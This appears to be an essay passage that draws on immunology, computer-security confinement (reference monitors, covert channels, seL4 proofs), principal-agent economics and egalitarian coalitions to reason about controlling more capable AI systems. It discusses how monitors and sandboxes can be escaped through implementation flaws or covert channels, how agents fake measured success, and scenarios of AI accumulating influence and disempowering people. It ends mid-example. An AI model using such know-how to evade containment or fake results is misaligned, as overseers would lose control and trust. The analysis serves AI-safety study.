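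Koebel and colleagues place this equilibrium between two other outcomes, elimination and escape. In escape, some tumor cell variants provoke a weaker immune response or suppress it, and grow into a detectable cancer. The longer an equilibrium lasts, the more chances such variants have to arise.

How far this applies to ordinary cancers is uncertain. Cancer rarely starts with an injection of a strong carcinogen at one spot, and Schreiber and Podack's *A critical analysis of the tumour immunosurveillance controversy for 3-MCA-induced sarcomas* describes a continuing controversy over how the immune system interacts with tumours that arise spontaneously.

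### What happens when doctors suppress immunity

Repeating the mouse experiment in people would be unethical, but organ transplants come close, because recipients take drugs that suppress immunity to prevent rejection of the new organ. In *Spectrum of cancer risk among US solid organ transplant recipients*, Engels, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2011) linked US transplant records to cancer registries and found that recipients developed cancer at about twice the rate of the general population.

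Not all of the excess comes from weaker immunity. Liver recipients had about 500 times the usual rate of liver cancer in the first six months, which is too soon for most new tumours to have grown, so many of these cancers were presumably present before the transplant. Some of the drugs may also cause cancer directly. But in Technology Networks' *NIH study finds broad spectrum of cancer risk for organ transplant recipients*, Engels says that the pattern of risk resembles that in people with HIV. People with HIV have weakened immunity without a transplant or anti-rejection drugs, so the resemblance is good evidence that immunity matters.

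Both groups are especially prone to cancers that viruses cause. *Variation in Post-Transplant Cancer Incidence among Italian Kidney Transplant Recipients* reports an overall cancer rate 2.3 times normal over 25 years.

| Cancer | Rate compared with the general population |
|---|---|
| Kaposi's sarcoma | 76 times |
| Non-melanoma skin cancer | 7.2 times |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 4.4 times |
| Lung | 1.3 times |
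| Colon, rectum and anus | 0.76 times |

One herpesvirus causes Kaposi's sarcoma, and another contributes to many of the lymphomas after transplants. For these cancers, the immune system may mostly be containing the virus. Transplant recipients had fewer bowel cancers than other people, whereas they should have had more if the immune system normally held back large numbers of ordinary bowel tumours. Doctors check patients for cancer before a transplant, which lowers the number of cancers found afterwards, and the drugs that suppress the immune system leave much of it intact. Even so, the immune system is probably not the main safeguard against many common cancers.

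Many of the body's safeguards against cancer lie inside the cell. Cells repair damaged DNA, and they stop dividing or die when the damage is too great. A cell usually becomes cancerous only after mutations have disabled several of these safeguards. The immune system then deals with some of the cancerous cells.

### Do larger animals get more cancer?

A large animal has more cells that could turn cancerous, and in a long-lived animal those cells have more time to do so. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but don't get vastly more cancer. *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017) concludes that very large animals must have evolved stronger defences than ours.

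A simple model shows how large the difference should be. Suppose a cell becomes cancerous after four particular mutations, each with a small chance u of occurring in any year. After t years, the chance that one cell has all four is about (ut)^4. If u were the same in both species, living 30 times as long would multiply that chance by 30^4, or 810,000, and having 1,000 times as many cells would bring the combined factor to 810 million.

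A species can cancel this out with a much smaller change in each safeguard. The two risks are equal if u is lower in people by a factor of 30 × 1,000^(1/4), or about 170. This is far less than 810 million because the risk depends on the fourth power of u. A species could also add a fifth safeguard that a cell has to lose.

Elephants seem to have strengthened an existing defence against cancer. The gene TP53 makes a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing or causes them to die. Humans have one copy of the gene in each set of chromosomes, while elephants have about 20, though many of the extra ones are incomplete. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that elephant white blood cells died about twice as often as human ones after the same dose of radiation. This defence removes damaged cells before most of them could become cancerous, so it doesn't depend on identifying a cancer,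 but it also kills some cells that would have been harmless.

*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) disputes the paradox itself, using post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles. Most earlier studies calculated the proportion of animals with cancer in each species and compared it with body size. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cancers directly, which they argue avoids underestimating the effect of size. They found that larger species get more cancer. The Asian elephant had somewhat less than its size would predict, but not exceptionally little.

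The effect is small, however. In birds and mammals, their estimate implies that the number of malignant tumours rises roughly as body mass to the power 0.126. An animal 1,000 times heavier would therefore have about 2.4 times as many, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 4.6. If every cell carried the same risk, it would have 1,000 times as many, before allowing for its longer life.

Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto never claimed that size had no effect, only that it was far smaller than the number of cells would suggest. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, makes the same argument. They seem right, and the disagreement is mostly over what to call a paradox. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as their size changed, because they found less cancer in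 lineages whose body size had evolved faster, after allowing for present size. Compton and colleagues object that this measure also counts lineages that shrank quickly, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The elephant data are too limited to support strong claims on either side. Compton and colleagues cite two studies that found tumours of some kind in about 41% of Asian elephants, but one classed tumours as malignant in 0.4% of the animals and the other in 14.6%.

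Cancer control therefore scales well with the number of cells, provided that evolution has time to improve each cell's safeguards. More cells give cancer more chances to arise, but a cancer cell in an elephant isn't a more capable opponent than one in a mouse, so Peto's paradox is poor evidence about what happens when each opponent becomes more capable. The improvements also took millions of years, during which many animals died of cancer.

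### When the defence fails or does the damage

The body does not remove every lymphocyte that reacts to its own tissues, and it needs other cells to restrain the ones that remain. When this restraint fails, autoimmune disease results. In type 1 diabetes, for example, T cells destroy the cells that make insulin. *Immunology's Coming of Age* notes that some immunologists questioned Burnet's distinction between self and non-self because such diseases exist. The distinction has held up as a general rule, with exceptions. A stricter filter would reduce the risk of autoimmunity but also remove receptors that might have fitted a microbe.

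The immune response can also be strong enough to kill the patient. In sepsis, the reaction to an infection damages the patient's own organs, and blood pressure may fall so low that the organs stop working. The patient can die even if antibiotics kill the microbe. A defence powerful enough to contain fast-growing microbes needs controls of its own, and these sometimes fail.

HIV damages the immune system, which would otherwise contain it. The virus infects helper T cells, which activate the cells that make antibodies and strengthen the ones that kill infected cells. Without treatment, the number of helper T cells falls over several years until the patient can no longer control infections that most people would hardly notice. WHO estimates that people with HIV are 12 times as likely as others to fall ill with TB, and 137,000 of the 1.13 million people who died of TB in 2025 had HIV.

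HIV also outpaces the antibodies. An untreated person produces around ten billion new virus particles a day, with so many copying errors that almost every possible single-letter change to the genome arises in that time. Patients make antibodies that block the virus, but these typically work better against the virus of a few months earlier than against the current one. Some copies of the virus also remain dormant in memory T cells, which are useful against other infections because they last for years. Modern drugs stop the virus from multiplying and let most of the immune system recover, but they don't remove the dormant copies, so the virus usually returns within weeks if the patient stops treatment.

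## From 1972: confining programs that nobody trusts

An antibody works only if it fits its target, so a virus that changes fast enough can escape it. Computer-security engineers have tried to avoid this problem by building barriers that confine any program, whatever it contains.

By the late 1960s, several people could use one large computer at the same time, and the US Air Force wanted to handle secret and unclassified work on the same machines. Anderson (1972) explained to the Air Force why this was dangerous in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. When a computer served one user at a time, its operators could run secret jobs separately. On a shared machine, only the operating system kept users' data apart, and a hostile user could write programs to attack it. Most of the operating system ran with unrestricted access to memory, so a mistake almost anywhere in it could give an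 attacker control of the whole machine. These systems contained 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to check them all.

### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed moving the security decisions into one small component, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks whether the first program's user has permission for that kind of use.

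The monitor has to meet three requirements. Every access must go through it, including accesses by the rest of the operating system. Programs must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly, which Anderson equated with being able to prove it correct. A monitor that programs could bypass or alter would protect nothing, and one too large to check might contain a mistake that lets them do either.

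Engineers now use the term trusted computing base for all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. It includes the monitor and the hardware it runs on. Anderson wanted to make the software part of this base much smaller than a whole operating system.

Suppose an analyst runs a statistics program that a stranger wrote, and the program tries to read a file of salaries. It can't read the disk directly, because the processor blocks disk instructions from ordinary programs. It has to make a request, which transfers control to the monitor at a fixed entry point. The monitor identifies the analyst, looks up the file and finds that the analyst may read it but not change it. It therefore lets the program read the salaries but blocks any attempt to overwrite them.

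The monitor needs only the user's identity, the name of the file and the kind of access. It doesn't examine how the program works or what it will do with the file, so the program's capability doesn't affect the decision.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an even simpler check, which hardware performs on every use of memory. The processor stores the lowest address the running program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. If these are 40,000 and 10,000, the program can use addresses 40,000 to 49,999, and the hardware blocks access to any other. Only the supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system, can change the two numbers.

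Such checks are only as good as the permissions they enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder note that finding out whether a user could ever read a file also means asking whether that user could change the file's permissions, or change who may change them, and so on. A program that runs with all the analyst's permissions can also misuse any of them without breaking a rule.

### The confinement problem

The statistics program has permission to read the salaries, but the analyst doesn't want it to send them to the stranger who wrote it. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considered how to prevent this. He observed that a program can harm its user either by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. Unlike a bad job, which produces wrong answers, a leak generally leaves no evidence.

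In principle, total isolation would confine a program. The program would keep no memory between runs and never call another program. Lampson considered this quite impractical, because a useful program can hardly avoid making requests to the operating system, and even innocuous requests can carry information. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if those were also confined or the customer trusted them. The supervisor has to be trusted, so its designers must make sure that no information leaks through it.

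Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. Some use storage that the supervisor maintains and that another program can read. Others use legitimate outputs, such as the bill for running the program. The rest use covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can send a message by changing how busy the machine is, and any other effect that an outsider can observe may also carry a message. Noise slows such a leak but doesn't stop it, because the sender can encode the message so that it still gets through reliably.

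Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and to have the supervisor enforce this. For example, the supervisor might slow the program down so that its speed reveals nothing. Nobody has to understand what the program is trying to send, but the designers do have to know that the channel exists. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

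Enforcement can also take a lot of resources, so he suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting a channel's capacity. This protects large collections of data much better than small secrets. At one bit per second, leaking a one-gigabyte database would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. Even at one bit per hour, the key would leak within 11 days.

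A true limit on a channel's capacity holds for any sender, however intelligent. But a more capable program can choose more valuable information to send, and if engineers estimated the capacity from the encodings they could think of, the program may find a better encoding.

### Designing for mistakes

Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had tried to penetrate many general-purpose systems, and that users had gotten forbidden information from every one. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious.

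One principle is to refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually shuts out somebody who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets somebody in and may go unnoticed. Another principle is to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, so that engineers can inspect the design line by line. This inspection is necessary because improper routes to data can also go unnoticed, since ordinary use doesn't exercise them.

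Another principle, least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its task requires. The statistics program would get the salary file but not the analyst's letters. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, because anything shared is a potential channel between them.

They also argued that security shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing the design. Some people with a military background disagreed, because they thought secrecy makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. But secrecy is a poor basis for containing a more capable system, which may work out the design for itself. Publishing the design also lets many people check it for mistakes before anyone relies on it.

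### A kernel with a proof

Anderson called for a monitor that people could prove correct, but the tools available at the time were inadequate. A project at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1970s completed only about a fifth of its proofs in five person-years. The first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel, the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, was finished on 29 July 2009 for a kernel called seL4.

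Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they verified the kernel, which is also called seL4. It is a microkernel, which means it does only a few basic jobs, such as managing memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. This kept it to 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is closer to the processor's own instructions.

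The researchers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, and proved that the C code never does anything else. In outline, for every starting state s and every sequence of events e, they showed that

outcomes of the code from s after e ⊆ outcomes the specification allows from s after e

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The events include whatever user programs might do. Klein and colleagues didn't model any particular program, but allowed user programs to change everything within their reach in any way at all. The theorem therefore covers all programs, "benign, buggy, or malicious", and it is equally true for a program far more intelligent than its designers.

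The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. A computer checked every step. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into tools and research that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about six person-years.

Student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. So ordinary use had found only a tenth of the known defects, even though the program was small and was written by experts who planned to prove it correct.

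Verifying changes also takes a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but verifying the code again took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions used throughout the proof. This approach would be much harder for developers of mainstream operating systems, which have millions of lines of code and change constantly.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions) were correct. It also did not establish whether the specification described what users wanted. The researchers later checked the compiler's output directly for some types of processor, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the other assumptions, along with one about devices that can access memory without going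 through the processor. The software that operates such a device runs outside the kernel, but a fault in it could overwrite the kernel. That software is therefore part of the trusted computing base and needs its own verification.

A correct kernel could still leak information if its specification allowed the leak. In a later paper, also titled *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) divided the system into partitions and proved that information flows between them only where the system's owner permits it. They assumed that all user programs were malicious, worked together, and knew the kernel's code and how the owner had configured it. The proof covers storage channels but not timing channels.

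Such proofs apply to one type of processor at a time. It took until August 2026 for Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends them, to finish proving that programs on AArch64, a common 64-bit design, can't learn information without authorisation.

### What isolation costs

To close leaks, Murray and colleagues had to forbid several of the kernel's features between partitions, including some whose danger hadn't been obvious, but they didn't have to correct its code. Devices could no longer access memory directly. Programs had to keep checking whether a device needed attention instead of waiting for it to interrupt them. Each partition ran for a fixed time in a fixed order, so that none could detect how busy the others were. As a result, a busy partition couldn't use an idle one's time.

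Despite these restrictions, a modified version of Linux could run with all its applications inside a single partition. Isolation is easy when a program needs little outside contact, but it gets harder when the program has to communicate with other systems, use shared equipment or act on somebody's behalf, because each permission that helps it do the work also gives it another way to do harm.

AI companies face the same trade-off when they put agents in sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what a program can read, change or reach. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a choice for one of Microsoft's agents between human review, which limits the agent's autonomy, and permanent access credentials, which increase the risk. The developers compromised by putting the controls in the software around the model.

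### Flaws beneath the proof

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in widely used processors. To save time, modern processors start work before it is clear whether a program will need it, and they keep recently used data in fast memory. Both techniques affect how long later operations take. The flaws let a program use these timing differences to infer data it had no permission to read.

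Operating systems rely on a description of what each processor instruction does. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that this description has never covered how long instructions take, so the features behind these leaks lie below the level at which an operating system normally controls access. The 2018 disclosures didn't refute any theorem about seL4, because the proofs assumed that the hardware behaved as modelled, and Murray and colleagues had explicitly excluded timing channels five years earlier. But anyone who had read "proved secure" as a promise about a real machine would have been wrong.

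Gernot Heiser (2018), one of seL4's designers, proposed extending the operating system's protection of memory to time, which would remove the covert channels these attacks needed. The operating system would give each program its own share of the relevant hardware where possible. Otherwise it would reset the hardware between programs and wait until a fixed moment before starting the next one. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors his colleagues tested lacked some of the operations this requires. An experimental processor now has them, but the proof that seL4 can enforce this protection is unfinished.

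### Finding the flaw

A useful rating for a reference monitor would be how long it withstands an attack, which is how the US government rates its security cabinets. This time can be calculated for some protections. There are 26^4, or 456,976, four-letter passwords, so a person typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million per second would need less than half a second. But a well-designed monitor may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack. An attacker then has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take.

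A monitor enforces the same rule however intelligent the program it contains, but a more intelligent program is more likely to find a flaw in the monitor's implementation. Suppose an implementation has ten flaws, any of which would let a program escape, and a mediocre program has a 1% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the monitor contains the program with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. If a better program has a 20% chance of finding each flaw, the monitor contains it with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, whereas an implementation without flaws would contain both programs.

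A long record of success against weak attackers is therefore poor evidence about strong ones.

Making the kernel small reduces the number of flaws but doesn't guarantee there are none. Heiser (2026), in an article also titled *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in commercial operating systems built on microkernels.

AI has recently made the search for flaws much more effective. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its emphasis on security.

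Verified code seems to hold up better. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses a test of lean-zip, a data-compression program with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Someone used the AI model Claude to run the program on varied inputs, and after 105 million runs had found two bugs, both outside the code that the proof covered. One program is slight evidence, but the result is what we would expect from the distinction between rules and flaws. When a proof has removed the flaws from one part of a system, a better search can find flaws only in the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

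Defenders can run the same searches and repair what they find. AI agents also produced the proof for lean-zip, which suggests that verifying a kernel may soon take much less than 20 person-years of human work. If proofs took less work, engineers could verify more of the trusted computing base, but they would still need other evidence that the physical processor behaves like the one in the proof.

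## From 1976: principals who know less than their agents

A kernel can stop a program from reading a file, but it can't check whether the program did its work well. Anyone who hires an expert has the same difficulty. A patient under anaesthetic can't watch the surgeon, and most patients couldn't judge the surgeon's technique even if they were awake. If the operation fails, the surgeon may have been careless or the patient may have been unlucky. Yet patients rely on surgeons every day, and most benefit.

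Economists call the patient the principal and the surgeon the agent. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which one person engages another to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. They were mainly interested in shareholders and managers. Adam Smith had complained about that relationship 200 years earlier, writing that company directors could not be expected to watch over other people's money as anxiously as their own.

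Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of such a relationship into three parts. The principal pays for monitoring, which includes setting budgets and rules as well as watching the agent. The agent may pay for bonding, such as insurance that compensates an injured patient. The third part is the residual loss, the harm from decisions that still differ from the best ones for the principal. Jensen and Meckling argue that guaranteeing ideal decisions at no cost is generally impossible, so their theory is mostly about the cost of control.

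### A bonus for success

Incentives make some actions more rewarding than others without blocking any. Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) analyses how much they can achieve when the principal can't see what the agent does. In the model, the agent privately chooses an effort a, and effort and luck together determine an outcome x. The principal sees only x and pays an amount s(x) that depends on it. Under the contract, the agent must expect to do at least as well as in another job, and a must be the effort the agent would choose given the pay.

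A simple case shows what this costs. Suppose effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent cares only about average earnings, could earn nothing elsewhere and has no savings, so the principal can't impose a fine. The principal pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. The agent will make the effort if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b

The bonus must therefore be at least 10/0.3, or 33.3. The agent then earns 0.8 × 33.3 = 26.7 on average, which is 16.7 more than the effort cost. Economists call this surplus an agency rent.

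Now suppose effort raises the chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.8. The bonus must be 100, and the surplus is 70.

| Chance of success without effort | Chance with effort | Smallest bonus | Agent's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 22.2 | 11.1 |

Effort costs 10 in every row. Control is most expensive in the second row because a lazy agent succeeds almost as often as a hard-working one, so success is weak evidence of effort. In that row, effort is worth its cost if success is worth more than 100, but the principal gains from paying for it only if success is worth more than 800. Between those values, the principal does better to pay no bonus and accept a lazy agent.

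The agent's skill affects these figures only through the chances of success with and without effort. A surgeon talented enough to succeed 70% of the time without trying is expensive to motivate, while one whose talent shows only with effort, as in the last row, is cheap to motivate. A wider capability gap could therefore raise or lower the cost of control.

The surplus disappears if the principal can impose fines. In the first row, paying the agent 16.7 for success and fining the agent 16.7 for failure gives the same reason to work, but leaves average pay at 10. Harris and Raviv (1979) found more generally that a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who doesn't mind risk. Such an agent could in effect buy the job for a fixed price and keep whatever the job produced. But most people mind risk, and few surgeons could afford to be paid this way.

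Holmstrom analyzed the case of a repairman who dislikes risk and whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a flat wage if the repairman did the agreed work. When the owner can see only when the machine breaks down, the best contract ties pay to how long it ran, which depends on luck as well as effort. In Holmstrom's numerical example, the repairman then makes half as much effort, and the combined welfare of the two parties falls by a quarter.

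More information can recover some of this loss. Holmstrom proved that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it reveals something about effort that the outcome doesn't already reveal. For example, an owner who can find out which component failed should pay the repairman more when it was one the repairman couldn't control. Even a very noisy signal helps if it costs nothing. The owner can also save money by investigating only after bad outcomes or at random. If inspections are accurate and the penalty is large enough, they can be very rare.

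The owner doesn't need to know how to repair the machine. But the owner does need an outcome that the repairman can't fake.

### Cheating on the measure

Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991) pointed out that a reward for one measured result can distort the rest of an agent's behaviour. A worker paid by the piece may neglect the machinery. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

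The bonus contract fails against an agent who can fake a success. Suppose the agent can make any result look like a success at a cost of 5. Faking then brings b − 5, while honest effort brings 0.8b − 10, so faking is better at every bonus, and a larger bonus widens the gap. The calculation for the honest contract holds however intelligent the agent is, just as a reference monitor's rule holds for any program, but a more intelligent agent is more likely to find a way to fake the result.

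A principal can forbid the kinds of cheating it thinks of, but contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. For example, a contract to deliver peas may not cover what happens if the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that research on such contracts could help with AI alignment, where designers also can't specify the right behaviour for every situation.

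### Do smarter agents cost more to control?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to criticise a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that machine learning would make easily measured goals, such as profit, much easier to pursue than the things people care about, and that systems that seek influence would come to dominate until people lost control. Hanson read this as a claim that agency problems would grow so fast with AI capability that people would end up worse off than if they had never delegated anything.

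Hanson replied that economists had found many things that make agents harder to control, including hidden information, noisy outcomes, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. But they had not found that smarter agents are harder to control when everything else is equal. Economists usually model agents as perfect reasoners, and the rents in those models still tend to be modest. He thought it plausible that agents who produce twice as much value would also waste or keep about twice as much, which would leave the principal better off. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers. He thought that anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

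Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), answered with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III, and probably had him killed. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten when his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where institutions punish serious abuses. A commenter objected that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too, and asked whether they depose children more often. Armstrong didn't make that comparison, so his examples show that a principal can lose everything when nobody punishes the agent, but not that a wider gap in ability makes this more likely.

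For *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched extensively and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. They didn't describe how they had searched, as a commenter pointed out, so others can't easily check the result. But the economist Takuro Yamashita agreed that such models are rare.

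Their most important point is that perfect reasoning in these models means picking the best option from a list, and the principal nearly always knows the whole list. In the bonus contract, the list has two entries, effort and no effort, and even an infinitely intelligent agent can only choose between them. Real intelligence also helps an agent think of options that the principal has overlooked. Carlier and Davidson mention an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine asked to make the oceans less acidic does so with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model that assumes the principal knows every option can't be used to estimate how likely such a surprise is.

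They also found the models too sensitive to their assumptions to give a general answer about how large rents would be. They doubted that modelling options the principal overlooks would help, because the result would follow almost directly from what the modeller assumed the principal had overlooked. Hanson disagreed in the comments, writing that ordinary principals overlook things all the time, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused a large share of real agency problems. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow easily from its assumptions.

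Hanson's reply is reasonable for the gaps that exist between people, which economists have had many opportunities to observe. We can infer little from it about agents far more capable than anyone ever hired. Economists haven't shown that control gets more expensive as agents get smarter, but they have hardly tested the idea.

Even modest rents might not be safe. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents, and he didn't think it did. AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence. If an agent buys a gun with honestly earned wages and shoots the principal, the shooting isn't an agency cost under the theory.

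Some researchers have applied the theory to current AI systems anyway. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several behaviours that AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. This overlap may help researchers find relevant theorems, but most of those theorems assume that someone can enforce a contract with the agent.

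### Coalitions against bullies

People have also restrained the powerful without written contracts or courts. Chimpanzees and gorillas have dominance hierarchies, and so do human kingdoms and states, but in many small societies the adult men are more or less political equals. In 1993 Christopher Boehm argued from a survey of such societies that their members keep them equal on purpose. Anthropologists had mostly explained the equality by circumstances, such as nomads being unable to carry enough property for anyone to get rich.

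According to the extracts in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm considered independent communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, including settled farmers and nomadic hunters, and concluded that followers in them dominate their leaders. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. In P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, he traces it to individuals' dislike of being dominated, which small communities turn into something like a shared policy.

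*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists sanctions that range from criticism and ridicule, through disobedience, desertion and removal, to assassination. Boehm gives several examples of assassination. A !Kung community in southern Africa may execute extremely aggressive men. The Iliaura of Australia handed a quarrelsome man over to another group's vengeance party, and the Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one person can kill by stealth at little risk, so even the best fighter has reason to avoid making enemies.

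These cases show that people sometimes act this way, but not how often they succeed. It is hard to know what the killers intended. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because the anthropologist Bruce Knauft thought they weren't consciously picking out aggressive people. Boehm later wrote that his interpretation met initial resistance and then became widely accepted, but he was not a neutral judge of its reception. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticises a long tradition of research, including Boehm's later work, for stressing how alike hunter-gatherer societies are and for assuming that our early ancestors were equally egalitarian. This criticism has less force against the claim that living people use coalitions to restrain bullies. Boehm himself thought that humans are naturally as inclined to hierarchy as other apes, so equality would take constant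 effort.

A coalition restrains a man through its numbers and needs to understand very little about him. But its members have to agree on who the threat is and act before he can deal with them one at a time. Boehm notes that a community can readily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police. Where clans avenge their dead, it is safer for the leader's own clan to kill him. A would-be ruler who is good at recruiting allies can therefore defeat this kind of control without being any stronger himself, as kings and chiefs did in many places.

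### Who enforces the agreement?

In a modern economy, the state does much of what the coalition does. Jensen and Meckling observe in a footnote that courts settle contract disputes and that the state can use its police powers to enforce contracts. A patient who wins a case against a surgeon, for example, can have the state enforce payment.

Carlier and Davidson thought this assumption would fail if AI systems became too powerful for human institutions to punish. They considered the assumption plausible for systems about as intelligent as people, or where other powerful AIs did the enforcing. They also argued that people would soon stop using AIs they couldn't hold to an agreement. A commenter reasonably doubted this, since people might not realise in time that enforcement had failed.

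Some agreements hold without a court because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. Holmstrom gives the example of a firm that keeps unwritten promises to its managers to protect its reputation among future employees. High pay can work similarly. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, discusses efficiency wages, which employers set high to create incentives. An employee who earns more than other jobs would pay has something to lose if caught shirking. This works only if the employer can replace the employee and the employee still needs the employer. Carlier and Davidson doubted that an AI too powerful for the police or the army to constrain would gain much by continuing to cooperate with people.

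Rivals help a principal judge an agent's work as well as punish poor work. A patient who suspects negligence can ask another surgeon, who understands the operation as well as the first one did. If an AI agent is better at its task than every human, only another AI could give a second opinion. The two AIs might coordinate, which is also a risk in proposals to have two AI debaters check each other.

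## From 1977: checking answers one could not find

Most patients can't judge a surgeon's work, but people can easily check some expert work that they could never have done. A hard Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but a child can check a finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that it keeps the printed clues and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. The check takes the same time whether a beginner or a supercomputer filled in the grid.

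### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problem, P and NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that P contains problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time for n objects grows no faster than n^k for some constant k. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Splitting a number into prime factors is in NP. One multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the first factor of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. For numbers with hundreds of digits, multiplication is still quick, but trial division would take longer than the age of the universe.

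Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything more, so the general gap between checking and solving is a conjecture. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons to believe it. Many people have looked for fast methods for the hardest problems in NP and failed, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP.

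Even if the belief were wrong and P equaled NP, a weak verifier could check answers as easily as before, and it could in principle find them too.

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted an example that readers can check for themselves. The Jacobian conjecture, which took its current form in 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map can't send two points to the same place. Alpöge credited an AI model, Fable, with help in finding a map that does. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his post, which turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

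(1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

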